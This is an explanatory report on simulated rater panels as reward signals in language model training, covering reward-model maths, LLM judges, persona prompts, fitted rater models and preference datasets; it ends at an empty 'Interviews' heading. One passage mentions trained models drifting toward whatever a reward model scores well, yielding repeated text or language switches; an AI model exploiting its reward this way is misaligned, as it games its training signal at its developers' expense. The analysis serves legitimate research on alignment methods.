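# Simulated rater panels as reward signals for language model training

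## How human ratings train a language model, and what a simulated panel replaces

A simulated rater panel is a set of models that predict how particular people, or members of particular groups, would judge a language model's answer. Developers combine the predictions into one number and train the language model to raise that number. The panel does the rating that AI companies otherwise pay people to do in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training procedure that ChatGPT made famous. Most of that procedure stays the same when a panel is used.

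### From comparisons to a reward

After its initial training, a language model continues whatever text it receives. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a large base model prompted to complete a sentence about the US president in 2006. It supplied the right name, then continued with unrelated text about executive orders, gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Developers therefore fine-tune such a model on examples of proper replies before applying RLHF.

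A rater reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. The people whose choices a developer collects are called the rater pool. Comparisons suit this purpose because people recognise acceptable behaviour far more easily than they can write down what makes it acceptable, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*.

Training produces many more answers than a rater pool could ever read, so developers fit a reward model to the comparisons and let it score the rest. A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer. The standard way of fitting it rests on a formula for paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If answer A has the score r_A and answer B the score r_B, the probability that a rater prefers A is

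$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1, the formula predicts that a rater will pick A with probability 0.73. The prediction depends only on the gap between the scores, so scores of 12 and 11 would give the same probability. To fit the model, developers penalise it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's choice. In this example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picks A and 1.31 if the rater picks B. Training adjusts the scores to minimise the total penalty over all comparisons.

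Suppose that 100 raters compare A and B, and 60 of them prefer A. The best-fitting reward gap is the logarithm of 60/40, about 0.41. The gap would be the same whether the raters were split into two camps or were all unsure and leaned slightly towards A. Halpern and colleagues describe the underlying assumption that raters are interchangeable and their conflicts are noise around a common truth. When raters really do disagree, fitting a reward model combines their votes, although nobody has chosen the voting rule.

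### The penalty that holds the model back

In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. In this report, "the trained model" means the language model being adjusted, known in papers as the policy. One widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each score with the group's average. It then makes answers that scored above the average more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

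Without a constraint, the trained model would drift towards anything the reward model happens to score well. Lambert lists repeated text and sudden changes of language among the results of such runs. To guard against this, developers subtract a penalty from the reward. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained model and a frozen copy made before this training began. Each answer the trained model writes has a probability under that model and a probability under the frozen copy. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of the first to the second. It is zero when the two models behave identically and large when the trained model often writes things that the frozen copy would hardly ever write.

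The weight of the penalty strongly affects raters who are in the minority. Suppose, in the earlier 60–40 split, that A and B are the only possible answers and are equally likely at the start. With a penalty weight of 1, the mathematically optimal trained model gives answer A 60% of the time, which happens to match the raters. With a weight of 0.1, it gives answer A 98% of the time. Halpern and colleagues make the general point that hard optimisation can magnify aggregation errors that looked minor when the reward model was fitted.

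### Letting a model do the rating

Human raters are the expensive part of this process. Lambert puts the price of one human preference label in 2026 at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and the price of a label from a language model at under one cent. An LLM judge is a language model that takes a prompt, one or more answers, and instructions for judging them, and returns a score or a winner. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which started the wider use of AI feedback, replaced human raters with an LLM judge for part of its data. The judge received two answers and a principle from a written list, and chose the answer that fit the principle better. A reward model then learned from those choices, and the rest of RLHF went ahead as usual.

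Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while a model's labels have little noise and a lot of bias. Collecting more labels from the same model averages out the noise but not the bias. Lambert also reports that much of the industry still regards human data as a major technical advantage.

### One answer on its way through a panel

An LLM judge of this sort gives its own verdict or applies somebody's written principles, whereas a simulated rater panel predicts what certain other people would think. A model first predicts each rater's judgement separately, either from a persona prompt (a description of the person placed before the question) or as a fitted rater model, which has learned from people's past judgements. An aggregation rule then combines the predictions into one score, which the training algorithm uses as the reward.

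Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, give a small example in which three travellers want a joint itinerary. Traveller A has four firm requirements and two mild wishes, B has only two mild wishes, and C has two of each. The trained model writes a plan. An evaluator reads the plan once per traveller, seeing only that traveller's profile each time, and estimates satisfaction at 0.40 for A, 0.95 for B and 0.80 for C.

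The plain average of these numbers is 0.72, which seems fairly high for a plan that fails one traveller badly. Zheng and colleagues give more weight to people whose needs are harder to meet, and fix the weights before anyone scores a plan. In the example the weights are 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24, which lowers the score to 0.55.

Whether 0.55 is a good score depends on the other plans in the group. Suppose a second plan has a predicted satisfaction of 0.70 for all three travellers. Under equal weights, the first plan scores slightly higher, so training makes plans like it more likely. Under the other weights, the second plan scores clearly higher, so training makes plans like the first less likely. The predictions for each traveller are the same in both cases.

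The rest of training can stay the same, because the algorithm needs only a number and the KL penalty works as before. A panel that scores answers directly replaces both the rater pool and the reward model. Developers can also use a panel one stage earlier, to supply the comparisons from which they fit an ordinary reward model, and it then replaces only the rater pool.

The travellers are an easier case than most because they are named in the request and their wishes are written out. Software can therefore check part of their satisfaction against facts such as prices and opening times. A panel meant to represent a country or a product's users has no such list of people and wishes, and somebody has to decide who is on it.

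### Judges, user simulators and personal reward models

Several neighbouring methods use the same ingredients, and the literature does not always keep the names apart.

The method most similar to a simulated panel is a single LLM judge. A well-known judging prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench tells the model to be impartial and to consider factors such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth. The model then gives one opinion about quality. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) instead assesses the judge "as an estimator of group judgments rather than a rater of quality". This distinction is useful because an estimate can be checked against the judgements of real group members. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) adds that most judging pipelines aim at a pooled signal, and that a judge can match average ratings while missing the differences between people.

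An alternative is to have a single judge score a response for everyone at once. Zheng and colleagues tested how steady such a judge is by changing only the presentation of finished travel plans, for instance the order in which the text discusses the travellers. One judge, Gemini-3-Flash, always gave identical scores to identical text, but reordering the travellers moved one plan's score from 3.5 to 5.5. With two travellers, the single judge was slightly steadier than scoring for each traveller separately and weighting the scores equally (a variance across rewordings of 0.45 against 0.60). With eight travellers, it was much less steady (1.57 against 0.72). The case for separate predictions therefore gets stronger as the number of people grows, at least for travel plans of medium or high quality. However, steady scores aren't necessarily accurate, because a panel can return the same wrong score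 every time.

Having several judges does not make a panel either. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025), each judge scores one quality of an answer, such as its ethics or its correctness in the subject, according to a fixed rubric. The simulated raters are separate personas that play the human annotators, and the system learns to combine the judges' scores to approximate human preferences.

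A user simulator is a model that writes the user's side of a conversation during training, while the score may come from elsewhere. In *MIMESIS* (2026), a frozen simulator writes the next user turn after every reply, and task rewards train the agent. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) shows that simulating the user and scoring replies can be separated. One version in its experiments has no simulator and trains on single replies to real conversation openings, with the same LLM judges, rubric and algorithm. However, *MIMESIS* also turns the simulator's private thoughts and reactions into coaching notes on individual replies, so the trained model does receive the simulated user's opinion, though not as a rating.

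A personalised reward model predicts what one user likes, so it doesn't need to combine different people's preferences. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) builds one by writing a personal prompt from a user's earlier interactions, and *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) has a language model condense the user's history into a short persona description that a reward model can use. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, fits a small reward model for each annotator, draws a jury from these models, has each juror rank the candidate answers and applies a voting rule to the rankings. This is the same process as a simulated rater panel, except that the winning answer goes to the user and isn't used for training. The demonstration also used simulated annotators, so it shows that the method runs but not whether real people would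 accept the jury's choices.

### Where the idea came from

Models of individual annotators were originally built for classification. Companies that filter toxic comments typically train a classifier on majority votes, which discards the labels of annotators who were outvoted. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) instead trained a model to predict how each annotator in a dataset would label a new comment. A moderator specifies the make-up of a jury, and the system draws matching annotators, predicts their votes and combines them. When 18 moderators of online communities composed their own juries, the verdict changed on 14% of comments. The model's predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model of the aggregate rating.

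Later the same year, *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) applied the approach to text generation. Small groups of people in the United Kingdom wrote their opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model drafted 16 consensus statements, and a reward model used each person's written opinion to predict how much that person would agree with each draft. The system combined these predictions using a formula from welfare economics and picked the draft with the highest score. Participants preferred the chosen drafts to the best human-written opinions in their group more than 65% of the time. Like a simulated panel, the system predicted individual ratings and combined them, but the people whose ratings it predicted were present and could say whether the predictions were right. The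 system used the combined score to choose among drafts, not as a reward for reinforcement learning.

Simulated rater panels draw on AI feedback, in which models are trained on judgements that no person made, and on the idea from survey research that a language model given a demographic profile might answer as such a person would. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* cites Argyle and colleagues (2022) for this kind of persona prompting and notes that it assumes the model adopts the assigned perspective faithfully. A persona may also call up stereotypes that the model associates with a group.

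Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) combined the two lines of work in *PERSONA*. They built 1,586 fictional Americans from census records and produced 317,200 preference pairs for them. For each pair, GPT-4 answered a question without seeing the persona, then rewrote the answer to suit that persona's values, and the dataset records the rewritten version as the one the persona prefers. When GPT-4 played the personas and compared the two versions, it chose the rewritten one 96% of the time. That figure is weak evidence of what real Americans prefer, because the same model wrote both answers and judged them. Castricato and colleagues also ran a separate check with 80 human participants, but those participants were imitating the personas too.

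## What a small human rater pool leaves out, and what a panel changes

The people who rate answers for AI companies are a much less balanced group than Castricato and colleagues' census-based personas, and often a smaller one.

### Who does the rating

InstructGPT, the OpenAI model of 2022 that led to ChatGPT, learned from the ratings of about 40 contractors. Anthropic's public dataset on helpful and harmless answers, from the same year, contains 169,352 comparisons by 115 people. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) points out that 28 of those people made most of the comparisons. Those 28 must have averaged more than 3,000 each. Only one person judged each prompt, so we can't tell from the dataset how often a second person would have chosen differently.

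Commercial pools have grown much larger since then. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media, reported that hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and rate and criticise the replies. Eight days later, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported, citing an internal document, that some OpenAI projects have more than ten thousand contractors.

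Even a large pool can be narrow, because recruiters look for skill. Mercor, a company that hires such contractors, told Cox that it chooses people for their "expertise and judgement". Nieman Lab's *Meet the journalists training AI models for Meta and OpenAI* (2025) describes how the gig-work platform Outlier and its competitors courted journalists. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* includes a Canadian graduate who looked for media work for four to five months before becoming a trainer for xAI's chatbot Grok. People like these are probably good at spotting weak answers, but they don't represent the full range of ChatGPT's 900 million users.

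Raters also follow instructions. According to the documents behind Cox's first report, contractors trained ChatGPT to flatter users less and to stop presenting itself as human-like. Their ratings reflect OpenAI's policy at least as much as their own tastes, so they would be a poor guide to what different users want even if the pool matched the population.

Cox's second report concerns contractors who use chatbots to do their work. Three people on OpenAI projects said that the rules forbid reviewers to use AI, and two of them said that contractors had lost their jobs over it. One contractor admitted to using AI and provided what looked like a termination letter. Reviewers watch for repetitive wording, telltale punctuation and suspiciously fast work, but they may not use detection software, which is described as unreliable in an internal document. It is unclear how common the practice is. The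 closest thing to an estimate is one contractor's remark that "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught. A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst.

Raters who choose at random weaken the reward signal but don't reverse it. If 80% of careful raters prefer answer A and a fifth of the pool picks at random, A's share falls to 74%, and the best-fitting reward gap between the two answers shrinks from 1.39 to 1.05. Raters who copy a chatbot's opinion add the chatbot's bias, and if many of them use the same chatbot, their mistakes all lean in the same direction. A developer who pays for human judgement may already be getting some model judgement without knowing which ratings contain it.

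### What broader collections found

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) paid 1,500 people born in 75 countries £9 an hour to talk to 21 language models. Participants chose their own topics and rated replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", with no guidelines on what makes a reply good. The sample still leans White, Western and educated, and everyone in it speaks English.

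The ranking of the models depended on who rated them. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than overall. A small Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Some of these differences could come from what people chose to talk about, since topic also affected the rankings. But participants who asked nearly the same question, such as whether God exists, still disagreed about the replies.

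Kirk and colleagues then simulated a small group choosing a model for everybody. They drew random groups of 10 to 100 people from their census-matched samples, let each group pick the model it rated highest on average, and measured how well that model suited the whole sample. Smaller groups more often picked models that served people worse. Groups of 100 American men also chose worse models for the whole US sample than mixed groups of 100 did. Groups of 100 white Americans chose better models than mixed groups as measured by the overall average, but their choices left non-white participants worse off. That last result is a good argument for keeping each group's predictions separate, because someone looking only at the average would have preferred the all-white groups.

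Any choice of raters also has limits. The most popular model in the US sample had only a 45% chance of coming first when a participant compared it with three others drawn at random.

PRISM invited people to discuss values and controversies, where disagreement is expected. Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, studied everyday requests, such as a funny wedding toast or tips on public speaking. The polling company YouGov surveyed 3,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 prompts. Each prompt had a default answer from a Llama model and three answers chosen to represent two opposing values and a balance between them. The two main value divides came from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One contrasts traditional with secular values, and the other contrasts concern for economic and physical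 security with self-expression.

Preferences varied widely within every country, but this variation did not explain the differences between countries. This is a problem for simulated panels, because a persona prompt that specifies little beyond nationality probably gives the model almost no information about which wedding toast that person would like.

The same study found a problem that more raters cannot fix, because raters can only choose among the answers they are shown. When 21 language models answered the prompts in English, nearly all their answers fell on the secular and self-expressive side, which matched only 41% of participants' preferences. On average, only 15% of four-answer sets sampled in the usual way contained a traditional answer, and 30% contained one that stressed security. A panel has the same problem, since even a thousand personas will find little to disagree about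 if the trained model writes eight nearly identical answers.

Zhang and colleagues raised coverage to 60% for traditional answers and 53% for security by simply asking a model for four answers with diverse values in a single prompt. They then had a GPT-4o judge label which answer in each pair better fitted a given value, and trained models on the labels. Models trained on ordinary candidate answers beat the originals on that value about half the time, as expected by chance, while those trained on the varied candidates won roughly 70–90% of comparisons. The same judge supplied the labels and the final verdicts, so the experiment isolates the effect of the candidates but doesn't measure what people prefer.

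Zhang and colleagues used this technique to collect a dataset, Community Alignment, from raters who earned between $28 and $90 an hour depending on country and education. It is the only one of these three datasets in which many people judged the same prompts.

| Dataset | Raters | Comparisons | Not in English | Raters per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | 115 | 169,352 | 0% | 1 |
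| PRISM | 1,500 | 27,172 | 1% | 1 |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 | 66% | at least 10 on 2,582 prompts |

Training on a broad pool seems to produce a model that people like better, though the reason is uncertain. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants about two years later to compare four models blind. Participants preferred the first reply of a small Llama model trained on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings in 28.5% of trials, against 22.0% for the same model without that training. A version adapted to each participant's own past ratings reached 31.8%. The trained models also wrote longer replies, and adjusting for length removed much of the pooled model's lead. None of the four was trained on a narrow pool of similar size, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from diversity.

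### Adding synthetic judgements to one person's choice

Collecting ten human opinions on every pair would show which preferences are contested, but it would multiply the cost of an existing dataset. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, tried a cheaper substitute. They kept the single human choice for each pair and had Llama-3 70B judge the same pair ten times, with some randomness in its output to imitate a group of annotators. If k of the n synthetic judgements favour one answer, the pair gets a margin of

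$$m = \frac{|k - n/2|}{n/2}$$

A 10–0 vote gives a margin of 1, an 8–2 vote 0.6 and a tie 0. Training subtracts this margin from the reward gap between the human's chosen and rejected answers before computing the usual penalty. With a gap of 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the synthetic vote is tied, the same as in ordinary training, and 0.69 if it is unanimous. The reward model therefore learns larger gaps for clear-cut pairs than for contested ones.

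The formula uses the size of the synthetic majority but not its direction. If all ten of the model's synthetic judgements contradict the one human's, the margin is still 1, just as if all ten had agreed, and training pushes harder towards the human's choice.

Padmakumar and colleagues tested the reward model on 25 pairs of answers from each of six datasets. Three annotators estimated how ten people would divide between the two answers in each pair, and the average of their estimates was the target. The correlation between the reward model's predictions and the target rose from 0.57 to 0.63 on prompts with several acceptable answers and stayed at 0.80 on prompts with one right answer. It rose most on PRISM, from 0.47 to 0.66, a dataset the reward model had not seen in training. It fell slightly on two of the four datasets the model had seen in training.

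The samples are so small that a correlation of 0.47 from 25 pairs has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.7, which includes the improved figure. The target is also three people's guess about public opinion, and Padmakumar and colleagues trained only a reward model, so the effect on a language model's answers is unknown. The ten judgements were repeated draws from one model rather than from ten personas, so they measure how much that model's judgements vary, which may or may not track how divided people are. The result is mild evidence that even this crude signal helps on subjective questions.

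### Pool and panel compared

A full panel also replaces the human choice. Its most obvious gain is coverage. A rater pool contains people who applied for the work and got it. PRISM was limited to English and to countries where the recruitment platform had eligible workers. A panel can simulate anyone a developer can describe, such as elderly farmers who have never used a chatbot. But the groups missing from rater pools are also missing from the data that could show whether the simulation is right.

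Human raters judge a fixed batch of answers, and the reward model has to extrapolate to the rest. In Padmakumar and colleagues' test, the ordinary reward model's correlation with the target was 0.73 on the datasets it had trained on and 0.38 on the two it hadn't, although the new datasets may have been harder. A simulated panel can judge every new answer as it appears. It also extrapolates, from what its underlying model learned about people, but it can at least predict each rater's judgment of the new text separately.

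A panel can cost more than human raters, even though each of its labels is cheaper. At the stated wage and an average of 70 minutes each, PRISM's participants earned about £15,750 in total, or 23 pence per rating. Lambert puts the cost of a model's label at under one cent. But a panel that scores answers directly needs one label per persona for every answer in the training run. If a run uses 10,000 prompts with eight answers each, and 100 personas judge every answer at half a cent per label, the labels cost $40,000, more than the whole PRISM wage bill. By contrast, a reward model fitted to human ratings scores further answers for very little. Developers can avoid most of the panel's cost by using it only to label comparisons for a reward model.

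Human rating can involve automation too. Slashdot relays a WIRED report that internal documents from GlobalLogic, a Google contractor, suggest its human raters were training an automatic rating system meant to eventually replace them.

In a human pool, nobody needs to decide how much each group counts. People who rate more answers have more influence, as with the 28 annotators behind most of Anthropic's data. Pooled training then combines the raters' choices much like a Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option points for every rival it beats. A panel's designer has to write the weights down, so other people can inspect them and object. Equal weights may still not mean equal influence. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that a simulator predicts some people more accurately than others. The people it predicts badly are poorly represented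 however much weight they are given.

The two methods also go wrong in different ways. If n raters share a bias b and have independent random errors with standard deviation σ, the average of their ratings has

$$\text{expected squared error} = b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Suppose that σ is 20 points on a 100-point scale and b is 5. The typical error is 5.4 points with 100 raters and 5.0 with 10,000, so the extra 9,900 raters reduce it by only 0.4 points. The bias in a human pool comes from who was recruited, and a developer can reduce it by recruiting different people. A panel's bias comes from what the underlying model gets wrong about everyone, so new personas that run on the same model will have the same errors. The formula also understates a panel's error, because the remaining errors of simulated raters are not independent either.

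Kirk and colleagues found one such shared error in *PRISM-X*. They had GPT-4o play each participant, talk to the four models and rank them. GPT-4o ranked the model shown first as the best in 44.9% of trials and the model shown last as the best in 7.2%. An unbiased rater would be near 25% for both, and the human figures were 24.1% and 28.6%. Shuffling the order cancels this bias across many trials, but developers can only correct for biases they know about.

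### The missing head-to-head test

None of these studies ran the most useful test, which would be to train one model on a real pool's ratings and another on a simulated panel's, then have people compare the two models.

Ding and colleagues came closest. They used collections of personas with ready-made preferences and had a small language model, Qwen3-4B, predict what each persona would choose. They then trained one copy of the model entirely on these predictions and another on the collections' own labels. The second copy was better at predicting the personas' preferences, but replacing a well-chosen 20% of the predictions with the collections' labels closed 75–86% of the gap. This suggests that a modest number of accurate labels can recover much of the performance lost to a weak simulator. However, the labels that stood in for human answers were synthetic, and the study measured how well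 the trained model predicted preferences, not whether anyone liked its answers.

*PRISM-X* used real people in both training and evaluation, but it used simulated raters only to evaluate the finished models. Its materials would suit the direct test well, since they contain both the participants' own ratings and the profiles GPT-4o used to simulate those participants.

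## How a simulated rater is built

A simulated rater needs information about the person whose judgements it predicts. Developers can supply a written description, a record of the person's past choices, or a longer account such as an interview. Few studies have built such raters for a training panel, so most of the evidence in this section comes from personalised reward models, comment moderation and survey research.

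### Persona prompts

The quickest method is a persona prompt. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) includes a typical example, which begins "You are roleplaying as the following person." Details such as age, gender, religion, education and household income come next, then an instruction to give this person's own perspective without hedging. If the person has answered earlier questions, those answers follow. To turn this into a rater, a developer adds a user's request and two responses to it, then asks which response the person would prefer.

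This method needs descriptions but no ratings. To create the fictional Americans in PERSONA, Castricato and colleagues drew age, occupation, income and similar attributes from the individual records of the American Community Survey, because standard census tables contain totals and show little about how attributes combine in one person. GPT-4 checked the profiles for contradictions and rejected about 8.5% of them. The researchers then added personality scores based on published statistics, along with quirks and mannerisms from a handmade list, and GPT-4 filled in the open-ended fields.

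A profile can have up to 33 attributes. One persona is a 73-year-old retired manager, born in the Philippines, who is a Democrat, loves gardening and often talks with her hands. Another is a ten-year-old girl who hums while concentrating and is "too young to have political views". The census attributes in a profile occur together in real people, but the personality and quirks come from other sources, so we can't assume that people with a given background tend to have them.

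Castricato and colleagues took 3,868 questions from PRISM, keeping those that GPT-4 classed as controversial. Each persona received 200 of them at random, with one pair of answers per question. The preferred answer in each pair is GPT-4's rewrite for that persona.

The rewriting instructions describe every persona as preferring short answers and require GPT-4 to use fewer tokens (word pieces) than the original. If GPT-4 complied, a reward model could predict nearly every choice in the dataset by picking the shorter answer, without learning anything about the personas.

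To check GPT-4's role-play, the researchers asked each human participant to imitate one of 20 personas and choose between answers to ten questions. They then compared the majority choice for each persona with GPT-4's choice. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. GPT-4 mostly scored between 0.6 and 0.8. If both answers are equally popular, a kappa of 0.7 means GPT-4 and the majority agree 85% of the time.

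This is good evidence that GPT-4 interprets a description much as people do, although people and models that share a stereotype would also agree with each other.

### Fitted rater models

Jury learning, the comment-moderation system by Gordon and colleagues, fits its rater models to people's judgements. In its dataset, 17,280 people rated 107,620 social media comments from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). Five people rated each comment, and each person rated at least 20.

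The system represents every comment, annotator and demographic group as a list of numbers. A language model trained on tweets produces the list for a comment from its text. The lists for annotators and groups start random, and training adjusts them, together with the network that combines all three lists, until the predicted ratings come close to the real ones. Film recommendation services use a similar approach, but they can rely on other viewers' reviews of the same film. A rater model has to handle text that nobody has rated, so it needs the language model to relate a new comment to earlier ones.

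Gordon and colleagues measured how much each kind of information helps predict individual ratings. A model given only the comment was off by 0.90 points on average. Adding annotators' groups, such as race, gender and political affiliation, reduced the error to 0.81, and also identifying the individual annotator reduced it to 0.61. Group membership therefore accounted for about a third of the improvement, which is discouraging for persona prompts that contain only demographics.

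Some of the gain from modeling individual raters may come from capturing how harsh each one is. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding a fixed offset for each annotator predicted individual ratings far better than a standard classifier. When a rater compares two answers, a fixed offset shifts both scores equally, so it doesn't affect which answer the rater prefers. Modeling individual raters may therefore help less with comparisons than with toxicity scores.

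Later methods apply the idea to language models' answers with a simpler formula. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, let all raters share a few reward functions and give each rater a personal set of weights. LoRe is short for low-rank reward modelling. For rater i, the score of answer y to prompt x is

$$r_i(x,y) = w_{i1}R_1(x,y) + w_{i2}R_2(x,y) + \dots + w_{iB}R_B(x,y)$$

Here R₁ to R_B are the shared functions and the w's are the rater's weights, which cannot be negative and add up to 1. Suppose there are two functions, one rewarding detail and the other plain language. Ana's weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and Ben's are 0.3 and 0.7.

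| Answer | Detail | Plain language | Ana's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

Ana's scores differ by 1.2 in favour of A, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives a 0.77 probability that she picks A. Ben's differ by 0.8 in favour of B, so the probability that he picks A is 0.31. The two raters disagree even though the functions describe each answer the same way for both.

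In practice, the functions are learned rather than chosen by hand. An existing reward model converts each prompt and answer into 4,096 numbers, and a small added layer turns these into the B scores. That layer and each rater's weights are trained together, using the same penalty as an ordinary reward model. Bose and colleagues average the penalty within each rater before adding the averages together, so someone who rates thousands of answers counts no more than someone who rates ten.

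Because weights cannot be negative, the model can represent someone who dislikes detail only if another function rewards the opposite. Freedman allows negative weights, so one juror can penalise a quality that another rewards.

### Adding a rater from about ten comparisons

Once the shared functions exist, a developer can freeze them and learn only the new person's weights. Suppose that Chloe joins Ana and Ben. Her two weights add up to 1, so only one number is unknown. She compares ten pairs in which, as with A and B, one answer scores 2 points higher for detail and 2 points lower for plain language. If w is her weight on detail, the gap between her scores is

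$$2w - 2(1-w) = 4w - 2$$

Chloe picks the detailed answer seven times out of ten. The best-fitting gap is the logarithm of 7/3, about 0.85, which gives w = 0.71. The standard error is about 0.17, so her true weight is plausibly anywhere from 0.4 to 1. Ten comparisons show that Chloe probably prefers detail, but not how strongly.

The figure of ten comparisons comes from Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), who use almost the same formula in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*. They found that using more than about six functions brought little further gain on PRISM questions, so a new rater adds only a handful of unknown numbers. Freezing the functions also makes the calculation easier, because the task becomes ordinary logistic regression, which has a single best solution. When a model learns functions and weights together, the two multiply each other, and training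 can get stuck on a poor combination.

Choosing questions carefully further reduces the user's work. After each choice, Shenfeld and colleagues' software looks for the pair of answers on which its prediction for this user is least certain. If Chloe's view on detail is already clear, another question about detail would add little information. Fifteen questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

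In the main test, personalised answers beat the original model's answers 77% of the time after five comparisons, 83% after ten and 85% after 20. However, the users were language models playing people with two assigned traits each, and a language model judged the answers. A separate test with 28 human volunteers used 15 comparisons to set each person's weights. The volunteers then preferred personalised answers to GPT-4o's usual ones 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). The shared functions in that test came entirely from synthetic users, so it is encouraging that the method worked for real people.

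Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on raters whose data had not been used to learn the shared functions. The table gives the share of each new rater's choices that the models predicted correctly.

| Raters | Comparisons per new rater | One shared reward model | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic users with very diverse tastes | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| PRISM participants | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |
| Annotators of Reddit summaries | 50 | 60.0% | 66.2% |

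The synthetic result is the least informative. Bose and colleagues created its users by taking weighted sums of the scores from ten existing reward models, so their preferences fit LoRe's formula by construction. The PRISM result is more impressive because it involves 643 real people and very few comparisons from each. The Reddit gain is less secure because it shrank from 6.2 points to 2.4 when each of the 20 annotators used to learn the functions supplied 150 comparisons instead of 100. With the extra comparisons, the shared model rose to 64.3% and LoRe to 66.7%.

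Cheap additions depend on good shared functions, and those require many different raters. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, derived a limit on how far a model's average error in training can differ from its error across the whole population. With m raters and n comparisons from each, the limit for large m is roughly proportional to

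$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}}\right)}$$

V_within measures how much the error varies between one rater's comparisons, and V_between measures how much the average error varies between raters. More comparisons per rater reduce only the first term. Suppose the two variances are equal and a developer can collect 10,000 comparisons. The limit with 1,000 raters making ten each is about a third of the limit with 100 raters making 100 each. This is a reason to recruit more people when building the shared functions, but it doesn't mean that one comparison is enough to learn a person's taste.

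### Personas written from past choices

A language model can also use a person's choices directly, as text in its prompt. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* describes a method for users who have made only 5 to 15 comparisons. It has three steps:

1. A language model predicts which answer the user chose in each past comparison and explains why. The software discards explanations that came with a wrong prediction. It makes ten attempts with random subsets and keeps the explanations that best help to predict other choices by the same user.
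2. The model turns the surviving explanations into a short persona.
3. With the persona in the prompt, the software looks for the past comparisons that work best as examples.

The result is a prompt containing the persona and the examples, which an LLM judge can use and a person can read. A correct prediction is only weak evidence that an explanation is right, because a model that knows nothing about the user would still be correct half the time. Testing the explanation on the user's other choices helps, but the median user in one of the two test sets had only seven comparisons in total.

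That test set comes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare anonymous chatbots. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge, SynthesizeMe predicted 62.0% of choices correctly. This was 4.4 percentage points higher than when the judge was given a list of remembered facts about the user, in the style of ChatGPT's memory. The margin of error on each figure is about four points. All the scores are low partly because the test keeps only pairs of responses on which several LLM judges disagreed.

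A few of a user's real choices seem to help a strong model more than a description of the user does. With this judge, the examples alone also reached 62.0%, so the persona may not have contributed to that result. The persona alone reached 53.7%, below the 56.7% of a judge with no information about the user. The smaller 8-billion-parameter judge did benefit from a persona, improving from 53.7% to 57.4%. On PRISM, demographic details made no clear difference to the large judge, which scored 53.9% with them and 54.4% without them.

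*PERSONAJUDGE* tested whether people's own explanations help a simulated rater predict their judgements. Thirty-two trained annotators chose between chatbot answers or marked them as neutral, then watched a replay of their work and explained their decisions aloud. The best prompt contained eight of a person's judgements with these explanations. It raised accuracy by 9.9 points on harmlessness and 5.8 points on helpfulness over a judge with no information about the person. Another annotator's examples helped far less, so the gain did not come just from seeing more examples. Adding records of clicks and reading time made the predictions worse.

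Even so, the method did no better than always predicting a person's most common verdict. This baseline is hard to beat when people often choose the same option, and 44% of all harmlessness verdicts were neutral. But the baseline would be useless as a reward because it gives every answer the same verdict.

### Interviews

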